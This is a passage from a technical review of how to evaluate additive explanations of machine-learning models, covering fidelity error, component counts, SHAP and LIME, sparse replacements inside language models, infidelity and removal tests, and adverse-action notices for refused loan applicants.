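The fidelity error is zero in every row, and the count never exceeds the number of features. But at $\lambda = 0.1$, the setting used for the team's main results, a feature's own value explains on average only 56% of the variance in its contribution, and other features explain the rest. At $\lambda = 100$ the model is a GAM, and it is slightly less accurate than the EBM and the NAM. So the NAE's accuracy comes from letting other features affect each contribution, which neither measure captures. The team partly remedies this by providing bounds. For any value of a feature, its contribution always lies between the lowest and highest expert outputs, whatever the other features are.

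The paper also lists an "explanation complexity" of $O(n)$ for NAEs and $O(n^2)$ for pairwise models, meaning that the count grows with the number of features, $n$, or with its square. The $O(n^2)$ figure is an upper limit, since the boosted GA²Ms in the CALM experiments had 0.9 pairs per feature and their count therefore also grew in proportion to $n$.

Lobet and Chiaromonte's pointwise-interpretable network (PiNet) is a self-explaining network without learned concepts. For images, the $z_i$ can be pixels. One part of the network produces a map of coefficients, and the last step multiplies the map by the pixel values and adds up the results. Because no layers follow this step, the map is part of the calculation.

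In one test, PiNets learned from 1,000 synthetic images to detect whether an image contained a triangle, and were about as accurate as ordinary image classifiers. One version with a poorly chosen architecture was also accurate, but its maps looked random, so an exact sum with good predictions can still be useless to a reader.

The other test used satellite images of floods. The PiNet learned only from the total flooded area in each image, while a standard segmentation network learned from maps that labelled every pixel. The PiNet's average error for the flooded area was 1,110 pixels, against 2,582 for the standard network. Its map of the water was less accurate, with an overlap score of 0.256 against 0.332. The area comparison favours the PiNet because it was trained to reduce that error.

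Lobet and Chiaromonte report no component counts. In the triangle test, the coefficients lie between 0 and 1 and in theory never reach 0, so every pixel that isn't completely black is a component. A person can still take in such a map at a glance, so the count is a poor measure of readability for images. Combining several PiNets doesn't lengthen the explanation, because the average of sums over the same pixels is also a sum over those pixels.

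### A fair comparison with SHAP and LIME

All of these models have lower fidelity error than LIME, whose total usually differs from $f(x)$. They match exact SHAP, which also has zero error for any model it explains. Xiong and colleagues contrast their exact explanations with SHAP's approximations, but that contrast doesn't apply to the total when SHAP is computed exactly.

For a GAM, SHAP returns the model's own terms. A SHAP value consists of the feature's main effect and its shares of the interactions, and a GAM has no interactions. With marginal averages, the SHAP value of feature $k$ is therefore $f_k(x_k)$ minus its average over the background data. The GAM's own terms and the SHAP explanation then have the same error and, apart from the effect of centring, the same count.

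SHAP can explain a GA²M with fewer components than the model has. It reduces the bike-rental model's 21 components to at most 11, because it splits each pairwise interaction equally between the two features involved. Sometimes a feature's effects also cancel, which removes another component. For example, if a feature has a main effect of +10 and one interaction of −20, its SHAP value is 10 − 10 = 0. Liu and Hiabu point out that a SHAP value of zero therefore doesn't show that a feature is inactive.

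The architectures have a clearer advantage in computing time. A GAM computes its contributions as part of making the prediction. KernelSHAP by default uses 2,072 evaluations for a model with 12 features, which with 100 background rows means about 207,000 model runs for one applicant. The saving is much smaller compared with linear models and tree ensembles, because SHAP has fast exact methods for them.

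Bassan and colleagues dispute the assumption that additive models are always easy to explain. They prove that with continuous features, computing exact Shapley values is #P-complete for NAMs and EBMs, even when the model outputs a number. This is less of a problem in practice, because the hard step is finding the exact average of each one-feature function over its whole range, and an average over the data is a usable substitute.

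Additive structure also makes it easier to find the shortest explanation that guarantees a decision. Suppose the lender approves an applicant who scores 630, and the cutoff is 600. The worst possible debt, credit history and income would lower her score by 70, 20 and 5 points. If her debt stays fixed, the other two can lower her score by at most 25 points, to 605, so debt alone guarantees the approval. In a GAM, it is enough to rank the features by their worst possible effect, largest first, and fix them in that order until the remaining features can't change the decision.

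For an ordinary neural network, the number of feature sets the search may have to check grows exponentially with the number of features. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for NAMs that needs only a logarithmic number of checks after some preparation of each one-feature network. Its explanations were also smaller than those of earlier algorithms.

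The other real advantage is that the components are part of the model itself. Lobet and Chiaromonte argue that post-hoc methods can make a black box look interpretable when it isn't. When features are strongly correlated, a post-hoc method can divide the credit among them in several ways, and the model may contain no such division. In a GAM, the division is built in, and the contribution of debt depends only on debt. One curve therefore shows the effect of debt for every applicant, and the lender can find and correct a strange bend in it before scoring anyone. This argument is convincing for GAMs and NAMs but weaker for an NAE or a PiNet, whose contributions can depend on everything else in the input.

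One argument against using these models is that they can be less accurate, which can mean worse decisions for applicants. Reading a model's true terms also doesn't guarantee that people understand them. *Interpretability-by-Design* cites earlier studies in which clinicians and data scientists misread plots of GAMs and GA²Ms. The terms can also change with the training data. When the CALM team refitted its models on five overlapping subsets of each dataset, all five versions had the same tree structure for 71% of features, including features that never had a tree.

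In 2020, researchers compared a self-explaining network with a black box that they had trained to be easy for LIME and MAPLE to approximate. On a breast-cancer dataset, the black box was 99% accurate and the self-explaining network 92%, but LIME and MAPLE approximated the self-explaining network better. When the researchers strengthened the black box's training penalty until its accuracy also fell to 92%, LIME and MAPLE approximated the black box better than the self-explaining network. The researchers concluded that training a black box this way was more effective.

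That conclusion depended on judging the self-explaining network by other methods' explanations. With its own explanations, the network had a neighbourhood error of 0.000031, about a hundredth of LIME's error on the heavily penalised black box. However, its explanations changed more between similar inputs. The experiment used one small dataset, so it isn't conclusive, but it shows why two models' explanation scores are comparable only if the models' accuracy is equal, or at least reported.

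A GAM seems the best choice for the lender whenever it predicts about as well as the black box. If it predicts clearly worse, a GA²M or a CALM is worth trying next. If the accuracy is still too low, the lender can use a black box with exact SHAP, which has the same fidelity error. The explanation's total is still correct, but the lender loses the readable curves.

### Sparse replacements inside a language model

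Researchers who study language models face a similar trade-off on a larger scale. They replace part of a network with a sum in which only a few terms are active at a time. A transcoder, for example, replaces one of the model's feed-forward layers with

$$y \approx \sum_{h=1}^{H} z_h(x)\, d_h,$$

where $H$ is large but at most $K$ of the $z_h$ are nonzero for any token. The count is the number of active components. For the error, researchers usually run the model with the replacement in place and record how much its prediction loss rises. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the word that actually comes next. Unlike fidelity error, a rise in loss compares both versions with the text, not with each other, so better predictions for some words can hide worse ones for others.

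Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, used larger components. Their "mixture of decoders" replaces a layer with

$$y \approx \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n(x)\, W_n^{\top} z(x),$$

where only $K$ of the coefficients $a_n$ are nonzero. Across four models with up to 3 billion parameters, this gave a smaller error than transcoders for the same $K$ and a similar number of parameters. But equal counts are not equally simple here. A transcoder's component adds one fixed vector, scaled up or down. A component in the mixture applies a whole matrix to $z(x)$, which has thousands of entries that are not sparse. The count of $K$ leaves out those entries.

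Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the weights themselves. They write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_{c} u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

Each term $u_c v_c^{\top}$, called a subcomponent, responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum equal the weights by definition, much as a GAM equals the sum of its terms. This does not guarantee that a few subcomponents can reproduce the model's predictions.

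The team trained a second network to estimate which subcomponents the model needs for each token. Training was also meant to make the others safe to switch off, fully or partly, in any combination. The team tested this on a small language model with 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 remained in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token.

The change in loss depends on which subcomponents are active:

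| Active subcomponents | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Unneeded ones partly switched off at random | 2.84 |
| Only those with an estimated importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only those with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The figure of 205 counts the subcomponents with an importance above zero, so the matching loss is 2.94. Pairing 205 with 2.72 would combine the count from a short explanation with the error of a long one. A rise of 0.23 means the model gives the correct next token about 20% less probability on average. The original model reached the same loss after about 12% of its training.

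The team also searched for the most damaging way to switch off the supposedly unneeded subcomponents. They measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which is closer to fidelity error than the rise in loss is, because it compares the two models directly. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Some subcomponents outside the 205 therefore matter in certain combinations, although the team argues that a good decomposition need not withstand every such attack.

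Comparing these results with transcoders requires a common unit, and Bushnaq and colleagues tried three: active components per weight matrix or transcoder, active components per reconstructed layer, and the total number of active parameters. When they replaced all four feed-forward layers, their method raised the loss less than two kinds of transcoder did at the same count, in all three units. But they had trained their method to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer separately. When they trained and tested the methods on matching objectives, their method no longer had a clear lead. The transcoders did worse when the test objective differed from the training objective, while the new method was less sensitive to the change.

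## Whether the components are the right ones

An explanation can have no fidelity error and only one component and still give an applicant the wrong reason for her score, because neither measure depends on which feature gets which contribution. Fidelity error depends only on the sum of the contributions, and explanation complexity depends only on how many of them are nonzero.

### Three ways to get a perfect score

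Set the base value to zero and define

$$\phi_1(x) = f(x), \qquad \phi_2(x) = \cdots = \phi_m(x) = 0.$$

The residual is $f(x) - f(x) = 0$ for every input, and the count is 1 whenever $f(x)$ is not zero. This works for every model, and the lender can label the component "income" without affecting either measure. With the usual base value of 640, the applicant who scored 585 would get a letter with one line, −55 for income, although income had raised her score by 20 points in the original explanation. No exact explanation with that base value can be shorter. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, point out a version of this trick that uses one component for all the features, and call the resulting scores perfect but uninformative.

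A less obvious trick is to move part of one contribution to another. For any function $c(x)$, let

$$\phi_1'(x) = \phi_1(x) + c(x), \qquad \phi_2'(x) = \phi_2(x) - c(x).$$

Moving points from one contribution to another doesn't change their sum, so it doesn't change the fidelity error. The applicant's contributions were +20 for income, −45 for debt and −30 for credit history. Moving 65 points from income to debt gives −45 for income and +20 for debt, so her letter would list debt as having helped. Moving all of debt's −45 to income leaves −25 for income and removes debt from the list, which improves the component count from 3 to 2. In general, $m-1$ of the $m$ contributions can take any values, as long as the last one makes up the difference.

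Neural networks provide a third example without any deliberate trick. Most of them compute their output from the last hidden layer as

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j} w_j h_j(x).$$

Taking $\phi_0 = b$ and $\phi_j(x) = w_j h_j(x)$ gives an additive explanation with zero error, using terms from the model's own calculation. But each $h_j$ is the result of all the earlier layers and can depend on every input feature in a complicated way. For the image classifier ResNet-50, this splits each class score into a constant and 2,048 terms, and a person may not be able to name any of those terms.

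The same layer also has infinitely many other exact splits. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$w^{\top} h(x) = \big(w^{\top} R^{-1}\big)\big(R\,h(x)\big).$$

If the first row of $R$ is $w^{\top}$, then $w^{\top}R^{-1} = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$. The sum has one nonzero term instead of 2,048, and that term equals the output minus the constant.

### What a restriction fixes and what it costs

All three examples use components that can be any function of the whole input. Suppose the evaluator instead decides in advance that each component may depend on only one feature:

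$$T(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} h_i(x_i).$$

A single curve can then match the model only if the model uses a single feature. Moving $c$ between two components no longer works, because $c$ would have to depend only on $x_1$ and also only on $x_2$. If the two features can vary independently, only a constant meets both conditions, and requiring each curve to average zero rules out any constant but zero. The last-layer terms qualify only if each hidden unit uses just one feature.

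If each contribution must depend only on its own feature, the fidelity error becomes informative, because it measures how well one-feature curves can reproduce the model. This restriction has to hold across applicants, because any contribution for a single applicant's income can be written as a function of her income. It is broken only when two people with the same income get different contributions for it, as usually happens with SHAP if income interacts with other features.

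*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns this idea into a test. SHAP and LIME return numbers rather than functions, so the paper plots each feature's contributions against the feature's values, sorts the points into bins and draws a curve through the bin averages. The sum of the curves is a predictor that an evaluator can test on new inputs. This works for LIME because its linear surrogate has a separate term for each feature. A surrogate tree has no such terms, so the evaluator would need another method to divide its output among the features, and the test would then evaluate that method too.

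Older experiments show how much the restriction can cost. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, trained neural networks on five datasets and built one-feature curves in several ways. One way was to fit an additive model directly to the network's outputs. Another was to average the SHAP values at each value of a feature. A third was partial dependence, the average output when everyone's value for one feature is set to the same number. The root-mean-square gaps from the network's outputs were:

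| Dataset | Fitted curves | Averaged SHAP values | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Loan scores | 1.74 | 4.83 | 3.85 |
| Magic | 1.78 | 2.15 | 3.17 |
| Pneumonia | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| FICO credit data | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The rows are in different units, so only comparisons within a row make sense. Individual SHAP values, computed exactly, would have a gap of zero in every row. The restriction shows differences that the unrestricted measure can't, most clearly on the loan data.

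How much accuracy the fitted curves lose also depends on the data. On the credit data, they predicted real outcomes as well as the network did, with an AUC of about 79.4% for both. On bike rentals, their prediction error was 0.98, against 0.38 for the network.

The team also ran a test with a known function, a sum of one-feature terms with every feature drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The fitted curves missed the network's output by 0.07 to 0.08. When the team added three interactions to the function and trained a new network, the error rose to 0.35. Most of that increase is unavoidable if the network has learned the interactions. One of them, $x_1x_2$, has a standard deviation of 1/3, and no sum of one-feature curves can reproduce any part of it.

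*Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) reported interactions in about 71% of the explanations in its benchmark and concluded that purely additive explanations would oversimplify the models. That figure is probably too high, because the paper's method also detected interactions in models that had none. A less accurate explanation can still be more useful. In a user study in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018), machine-learning practitioners made better use of additive explanations than of non-additive ones, although non-additive explanations such as trees tended to be more accurate.

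### Why the explanation is not unique

Tan and colleagues also explain why there is often no single correct additive explanation, even after an evaluator has fixed the form of the components. If a model has interactions, someone has to decide how much of each interaction to assign to each feature. Correlated features create the same ambiguity even in a model without interactions.

Suppose the lender subtracts 9 points when an applicant has both high debt ($d = 1$) and low income ($l = 1$). There are many ways to write this penalty, including

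$$-9dl \;=\; 2.25 - 4.5d - 4.5l - 9\big(d - \tfrac12\big)\big(l - \tfrac12\big).$$

The left-hand version gives neither debt nor income an effect of its own. In the right-hand version, high debt and low income each lower the score by 4.5 points, and an interaction adjusts the total. The two versions agree on every applicant's score. Requiring the interaction to average zero over each feature selects the right-hand version if half of the applicants have high debt and half have low income. Different proportions would give different effects, so the "effect of debt" would depend on who else applied.

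Tan and colleagues compare several ways of dividing an interaction between features. The main effect leaves the interaction out, which understates each feature's influence. The total effect gives each feature the interaction's full average effect, which counts the interaction more than once. Shapley values split it equally, and a fitted additive model includes whatever part of it improves the fit.

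In the team's test function, the terms that contain $x_4$ are $\exp(-2x_4^2)$ and the interaction $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$. Averaging the interaction over $x_3$ gives

$$\text{main effect} = e^{-2x_4^2}, \qquad \text{total effect} = e^{-2x_4^2} + \frac{1}{2|x_4| + 1}.$$

Moving $x_4$ from 1 to 0 raises the main effect by 0.86 and the total effect by 1.53. For $x_1$ and $x_2$, the main and total effects are identical because $x_1x_2$ averages to zero, so neither curve shows that the features interact.

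The team concludes that all these divisions are valid and that there is no way to measure which is better. That seems right about what $x_4$ "really" contributes. Because the features here are independent, the total effect gives the curve with the lowest squared error, but a good fit doesn't settle which feature should get credit for an interaction. LIME's contributions are also ambiguous, since they depend on how it weights the altered copies, as Sarpong and Commey note.

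Correlated features make it cheap to move contributions around again. In the bike-rental data, the temperature and the "feeling temperature" have a correlation of 0.988. Suppose someone takes an effect of 10 rentals per standard deviation away from one curve and adds it to the other. The total changes by a root-mean-square amount of only

$$10\sqrt{2(1 - 0.988)} \approx 1.5 \text{ rentals}.$$

The two explanations would give very different accounts of the temperature but have almost the same fidelity error.

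Tan and colleagues tested this by doubling the recorded number of rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18, leaving the feeling temperature unchanged. They then trained a new network and explained it. Both features' curves had a bump, although the change depended only on temperature. The experiment can't show whether the explanation or the network spread the effect over both features, since a network can fit the data about equally well with either of two nearly identical inputs. In either case, it is safer to read the two curves together.

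### Signal cancellation

Interactions can also hide a feature completely. A SHAP value of zero can be the sum of a main effect and an interaction that cancel, and Liu and Hiabu show that averaged curves have a similar weakness. Their example is

$$f(x) = x_1^2\, x_2\,(1 + x_3),$$

where the features are independent and $x_2$ and $x_3$ both average −1. The partial dependence on $x_1$ is

$$x_1^2 \cdot \mathbb{E}[x_2] \cdot \mathbb{E}[1 + x_3] = x_1^2 \cdot (-1) \cdot 0 = 0.$$

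The curves for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are flat, although changing $x_1$ from 1 to 3 multiplies the output by nine. Only $x_3$ has a visible effect, $-(1+x_3)$.

An explanation made of these curves looks very simple, with one component, but it accounts for only about 10% of the output's variance (0.64 out of 6.24, with the paper's distributions). This problem shows up in the restricted explanation's fidelity error but not in SHAP's, because exact SHAP values always add up to the difference between the output and its average. The SHAP values for $x_1$ are mostly nonzero for individual inputs, but they average zero at each value of $x_1$, so a curve drawn through them would be flat too.

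Liu and Hiabu's remedy is to build the model from products instead of sums of curves. Tensor separation learning, their method, predicts with

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{R}\Big(\lambda_+^{(\ell)} \prod_{j} m_{+,j}^{(\ell)}(x_j) \;-\; \lambda_-^{(\ell)} \prod_{j} m_{-,j}^{(\ell)}(x_j)\Big),$$

where every factor $m$ is positive and depends on one feature. Averaging a product over the other features multiplies the remaining curve by a constant but keeps its shape. The effect of $x_1$ therefore stays visible as long as the reader sees the positive and negative products separately, and in the example the method recovered its quadratic shape.

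However, the products don't make the explanation unique. If the data fall into two separate regions, one factor can be doubled and another halved within one region without changing any prediction for the data. Liu and Hiabu found that fits to different random samples sometimes produced two distinct sets of curves. The component count is also hard to interpret. A model with $R = 2$ has at most four products, but each can involve every feature, so a reader may have dozens of curves to study.

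### Tests with known contributions

If a model is built as a sum, its true contributions are known, and an evaluator can compare an explanation with them directly. Carmichael and Scheirer did this in 2021 and 2023 for several explainers, including LIME, SHAP and MAPLE. An explainer may give separate numbers for debt and income where the model has one interaction term, so their algorithm first links a model term to an explainer's component whenever the two share a feature. It then compares the sums within each connected group, in this case debt plus income with the interaction term.

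This makes the test lenient, since it ignores how the explainer divides an interaction. If all the features of a network interact, there is only one group, and the test compares only the totals. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore also score the matching. For each link, they divide the number of shared features by the number of features in either component, then average the results over all links. A perfect match scores 1. If a model has three one-feature terms and the explainer uses a single component for all three features, the score is 1/3, so the one-component trick can be detected.

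Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, applied the test to 2,000 synthetic models and to models trained on four real datasets. For the real datasets they report the cosine distance, which is 0 if the contributions are proportional to the true ones and 1 if the two sets are unrelated:

| Dataset and model | SHAP | LIME | MAPLE | Partial dependence |
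|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing, GAM | 0.001 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
| Boston housing, neural network | 0.001 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.000 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.821 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.328 |
| FICO, GAM | 0.003 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
| FICO, neural network | 0.001 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
| MNIST digits, neural network | 0.049 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

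SHAP was by far the best, but the test favours it somewhat. SHAP measures each contribution relative to an average, so the test adds the true average contribution back before comparing. LIME puts such constants into its intercept, and the test makes no similar correction for this. This may partly explain LIME's very high errors on GAMs, whose curves modellers usually shift to average zero.

The study also checked whether explainers with more accurate totals had more accurate contributions. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.20 for the FICO GAM to 1.00 for the COMPAS network. An accurate total therefore doesn't reliably indicate accurate contributions, even for models that are sums.

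On the synthetic models, every explainer's errors grew with the number of features, interactions and features per interaction. LIME failed on many of the larger models and succeeded on the simpler ones, which is the only reason it seemed to improve as features were added.

Akhavan Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues ran a similar test in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* (2024), using a model that ranks search results by adding up 100 one-feature scores, with no interactions. They explained the documents the model ranked second and tenth for 20 queries. They then measured how much each explanation's most important features overlapped with the model's own, combining the results for lists of top features of different lengths. Higher scores are better.

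For documents ranked second, with 5,000 altered copies, the best of the team's new LIME variants scored 2.46. Ordinary LIME scored 1.94 and SHAP 1.96, barely better than the 1.93 for random numbers. On the study's other measure, which gives more weight to the top of the list, most methods and random numbers scored about 0.2.

The result for SHAP is surprising, because exact SHAP values for this model would be the model's own terms minus their averages. The settings are a more likely cause than the Shapley formula. The study ranked the true contributions without subtracting their averages, which can change the order. Standard LIME and SHAP also selected features before fitting, which leaves the other features tied at zero and makes their order arbitrary. The new variants skipped that step, drew their copies differently and used yes-or-no labels, so the results don't show which change produced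 their advantage.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) ran a similar check on a model with exact feature importances for a whole dataset. It compared each method's ranking with the exact one using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. KernelSHAP's ranking reached 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500. LIME's stayed near 0.626 regardless of the number of samples.

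According to the paper, LIME misidentified roughly half of the ten most important features. The reported overlap of 0.45 suggests a slightly better result, with about six of the ten identified correctly. Overlap is the number of features shared by the two top-ten lists divided by the number that appear in either list, so six shared features would give 6/14, or 0.43.

### Error in the sum and error in the surrogate

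Known contributions are rarely available for large networks, but researchers can still find out where a gap comes from. For concept-based explanations, the framework that Kůr and colleagues published in September 2026 separates two errors. One is the error in the surrogate, the model rebuilt from a few concepts. The other is the error in the sum, the gap between the contributions' total and the surrogate's output.

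The team measured both errors on ResNet-50 with 5, 25 or 50 concepts, using images that weren't used to fit the concepts. For the four methods with an affine decoder (the step that rebuilds the network's representation from the concepts), the error in the sum was below 0.00002, while the error in the surrogate was about 6. A more accurate sum therefore wouldn't have brought the explanation noticeably closer to the network's scores.

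A surrogate can be inaccurate because the concepts have lost information or because the last layer uses the remaining information poorly. To tell these apart, the team trained new final layers, including non-linear ones, on the concepts. This lowered the error by at most about 9%, so lost information is the more likely cause. Keeping all 2,048 channels would bring both errors to zero, but it would also bring back the unreadable last-layer explanation. The error of 6 results from limiting the description of the network to at most 50 concepts.

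The team also proved that the error in the surrogate is at most the error in the reconstructed representation times a constant, which depends on how strongly the last layer can amplify a change. In the experiments, the actual error was about a quarter or a tenth of this limit, depending on the layer, because much of the reconstruction error was in directions that hardly affect the scores. An accurate reconstruction therefore guarantees an accurate surrogate, but the surrogate can be accurate even when the reconstruction isn't.

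With a non-linear decoder, the contributions may not add up to the surrogate's output. The team computed contributions by removing one of the 50 concepts at a time, and their total differed from the surrogate's output by more than 4. Multiplying each concept by the output's gradient kept the gap below 0.1. Removing concepts nevertheless gave totals closer to the network's scores than the surrogate's own output was, because the error in the total partly cancelled the surrogate's error. Reporting only the overall fidelity error would therefore have overstated the explanation's accuracy.

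Neither error measures whether people can recognise what a concept stands for, and Kůr and colleagues say this needs separate evaluation. They cite SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark for sparse autoencoders, one of the methods they tested. SAEBench found that improvements on the usual proxy measures did not always improve results in practical tests of interpretability.

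## Testing the explanation on changed inputs

Fidelity error measures how closely the terms of an explanation add up to the model's output for an applicant's actual data. But an applicant who reads "−45 for debt" will probably conclude that she could gain about 45 points by reducing her debt to a normal level. Sarpong and Commey found published applied papers that make a similar inference, treating a feature's contribution as the change in output when that feature rises by one unit. They point out that no standard attribution method supports this interpretation without strong extra assumptions.

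An evaluator can test such readings by changing the input and running the model again. This shows how the model responds, but not what would happen in the applicant's life, where paying off a loan might also change her credit history.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure for this. Let $I$ be the amount subtracted from each feature of $x$, drawn at random from a distribution that the evaluator chooses. Let $a_j$ be the effect that the explanation assigns to one unit of feature $j$. Then

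$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\Big(\sum_j a_j I_j - \big[f(x) - f(x - I)\big]\Big)^2\Big].$$

The sum is the change in output predicted by the explanation, and the term in square brackets is the actual change in the model's output. For a linear surrogate, infidelity equals the mean squared neighbourhood error after anchoring.

Now suppose the evaluator uses only one change, from $x$ to a fixed baseline $b$, so that $I = x - b$. With $\phi_j = a_j(x_j - b_j)$ and $\phi_0 = f(b)$, infidelity becomes

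$$\Big(f(x) - \phi_0 - \sum_j \phi_j\Big)^2,$$

which is the squared residual. For an explanation with a single reference input, fidelity error therefore tests only what happens when every feature moves to the baseline at once.

The model $3x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ shows what the other changes add. Its output is 5 at (1, 1) and −3 at the baseline (−1, −1). Starting from (1, 1), the output falls by 8 if $x_1$ flips, by 4 if $x_2$ flips and by 8 if both flip.

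| Contributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Squared gap, both flipped | Infidelity, one flipped at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 (Shapley values) | 0 | 4 |
| 2 and 6 (swapped) | 0 | 20 |
| 8 and 4 | 16 | 0 |

Swapping the contributions doesn't affect the sum, but it raises the infidelity from 4 to 20. No explanation can score zero in both columns, because the separate drops add up to 12 and the joint drop is only 8.

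The choice of changes affects which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues proved that several popular methods each have the lowest possible infidelity for some distribution of changes. The gradient does best when the changes are tiny and affect one feature, occlusion when they set one feature at a time to zero, and the Shapley value when they follow SHAP's own weights. An evaluator who uses SHAP's weights has picked SHAP before running the test, so the changes should be based on what readers want to know.

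Yeh and colleagues also measure sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation when the input changes slightly. An explanation that is the same for every input has zero sensitivity, the best possible score, so sensitivity is useful only alongside infidelity.

### Removing and keeping features

Other tests use only the order of the contributions. Let $R$ be the $k$ features with the largest contributions, and let $s$ be the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of the predicted class. Two common measures are

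$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(\text{only } R).$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the important features should lower the score, and low sufficiency, because those features should support the output by themselves. Relevance error measures something similar to sufficiency, but it lets the remaining features vary instead of removing them.

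Since the results depend on $k$, researchers often average over several values. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) used the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the words or word pieces, as ranked by LIME and KernelSHAP. A deletion test removes the features one by one, most important first, and measures the area under the curve of the remaining score, where a smaller area is better. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the features in the same order, so a larger area is better. *Shapley in Context* also removed the least important features and found that this changed the output much less than removing the most important ones. This test is easy to pass, so it only rules out useless rankings.

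These tests can disagree about very simple models. Suppose the lender deducts 10 points if an applicant has a missed payment or a past default, with no extra deduction for having both, and 6 points for high debt. An applicant with all three problems loses 16 points. Here are two explanations of that deduction:

| Explanation | Missed payment | Default | Debt | Top reason | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
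|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | Missed payment | 0 | 6 |
| B (Shapley values) | 5 | 5 | 6 | Debt | 6 | 10 |

Both explanations have zero fidelity error. Comprehensiveness for the top reason favours B, because removing A's top reason, the missed payment, changes nothing while the default remains. Sufficiency favours A, because a missed payment alone accounts for 10 of the 16 points. Deletion also favours B, with the remaining deduction going 16, 16, 10, 0 for A and 16, 10, 10, 0 for B. Insertion favours A, as sufficiency does. If the letter has room for two reasons and the tie in B is resolved in favour of the missed payment, both explanations contain the same pair and the disagreement disappears.

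### Three choices in every criterion

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a different explanation of the same output best. Their model has four yes-or-no features and scores 20 when all four are present and 0 when none are. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature, and adding a feature never lowers it. The infidelity test removes one feature at a time, and the other two tests use the top two features.

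| Contributions | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation has a perfect infidelity score but the worst score on the other two tests. This is because features 1 and 2 score only 1 point by themselves, even though each matters more than features 3 and 4 when the rest are present. Fidelity error and complexity can't show which of the last two explanations is better, because both add up to 10 instead of 20 and have four components.

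To locate such disagreements, the team splits a criterion into three parts: which changed inputs it compares with $x$, how it assesses the model's response to each, and how it combines the assessments. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual change in the model's output over random changes to $x$. Faithfulness correlation instead replaces random fixed-size sets of features and computes the correlation between the drop in score and the sum of the contributions in each set. Doubling every contribution doesn't change the correlation, so an explanation with a badly wrong total can still score perfectly.

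The eight criteria that the team rewrote in this form fall into three groups. The first group tests whether the contributions predict changes in the score, the second whether the score depends on the listed features, and the third whether those features are enough to support the score.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the disagreement arises because people fill in a vague requirement in different ways, not because they have rival ideas of what faithfulness is or measure one agreed quantity with different errors. All eight criteria judge the explanation against the model's outputs, but a list of reasons can be read as more than one claim. "Debt and credit history" could mean that the denial depended on them or that they were enough to cause it, so someone has to choose a reading before testing the explanation.

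This is convincing for the eight criteria, but the framework partly determines the answer in advance because it allows only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must follow the model's internal calculation defines faithfulness differently, and the team acknowledges that this view is possible.

### Notices to refused loan applicants

The team's case study is the notice of principal reasons that US creditors must send when they refuse credit. The official interpretation of the rules forbids leaving out a principal reason, but it doesn't require creditors to describe how a factor hurt the applicant or to use a particular method of selecting reasons. The regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the rules on notices still apply.

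The Wells Fargo procedure uses Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds of default between the applicant and an approved reference applicant, and the notice names the feature groups with the largest contributions. Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure ranks notices in exactly the same order as a version of faithfulness correlation that replaces random groups of features with the reference applicant's values and uses SHAP's weights.

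They then judge these choices by the notice's purpose. The notice has to explain why the creditor denied the application instead of approving it, which favours a reference that would be approved. It should also show applicants where they fell short, which favours a reference just above the cutoff. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation uses a similar benchmark, the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's researchers allow such a reference, but their illustration uses a much stronger one, at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor.

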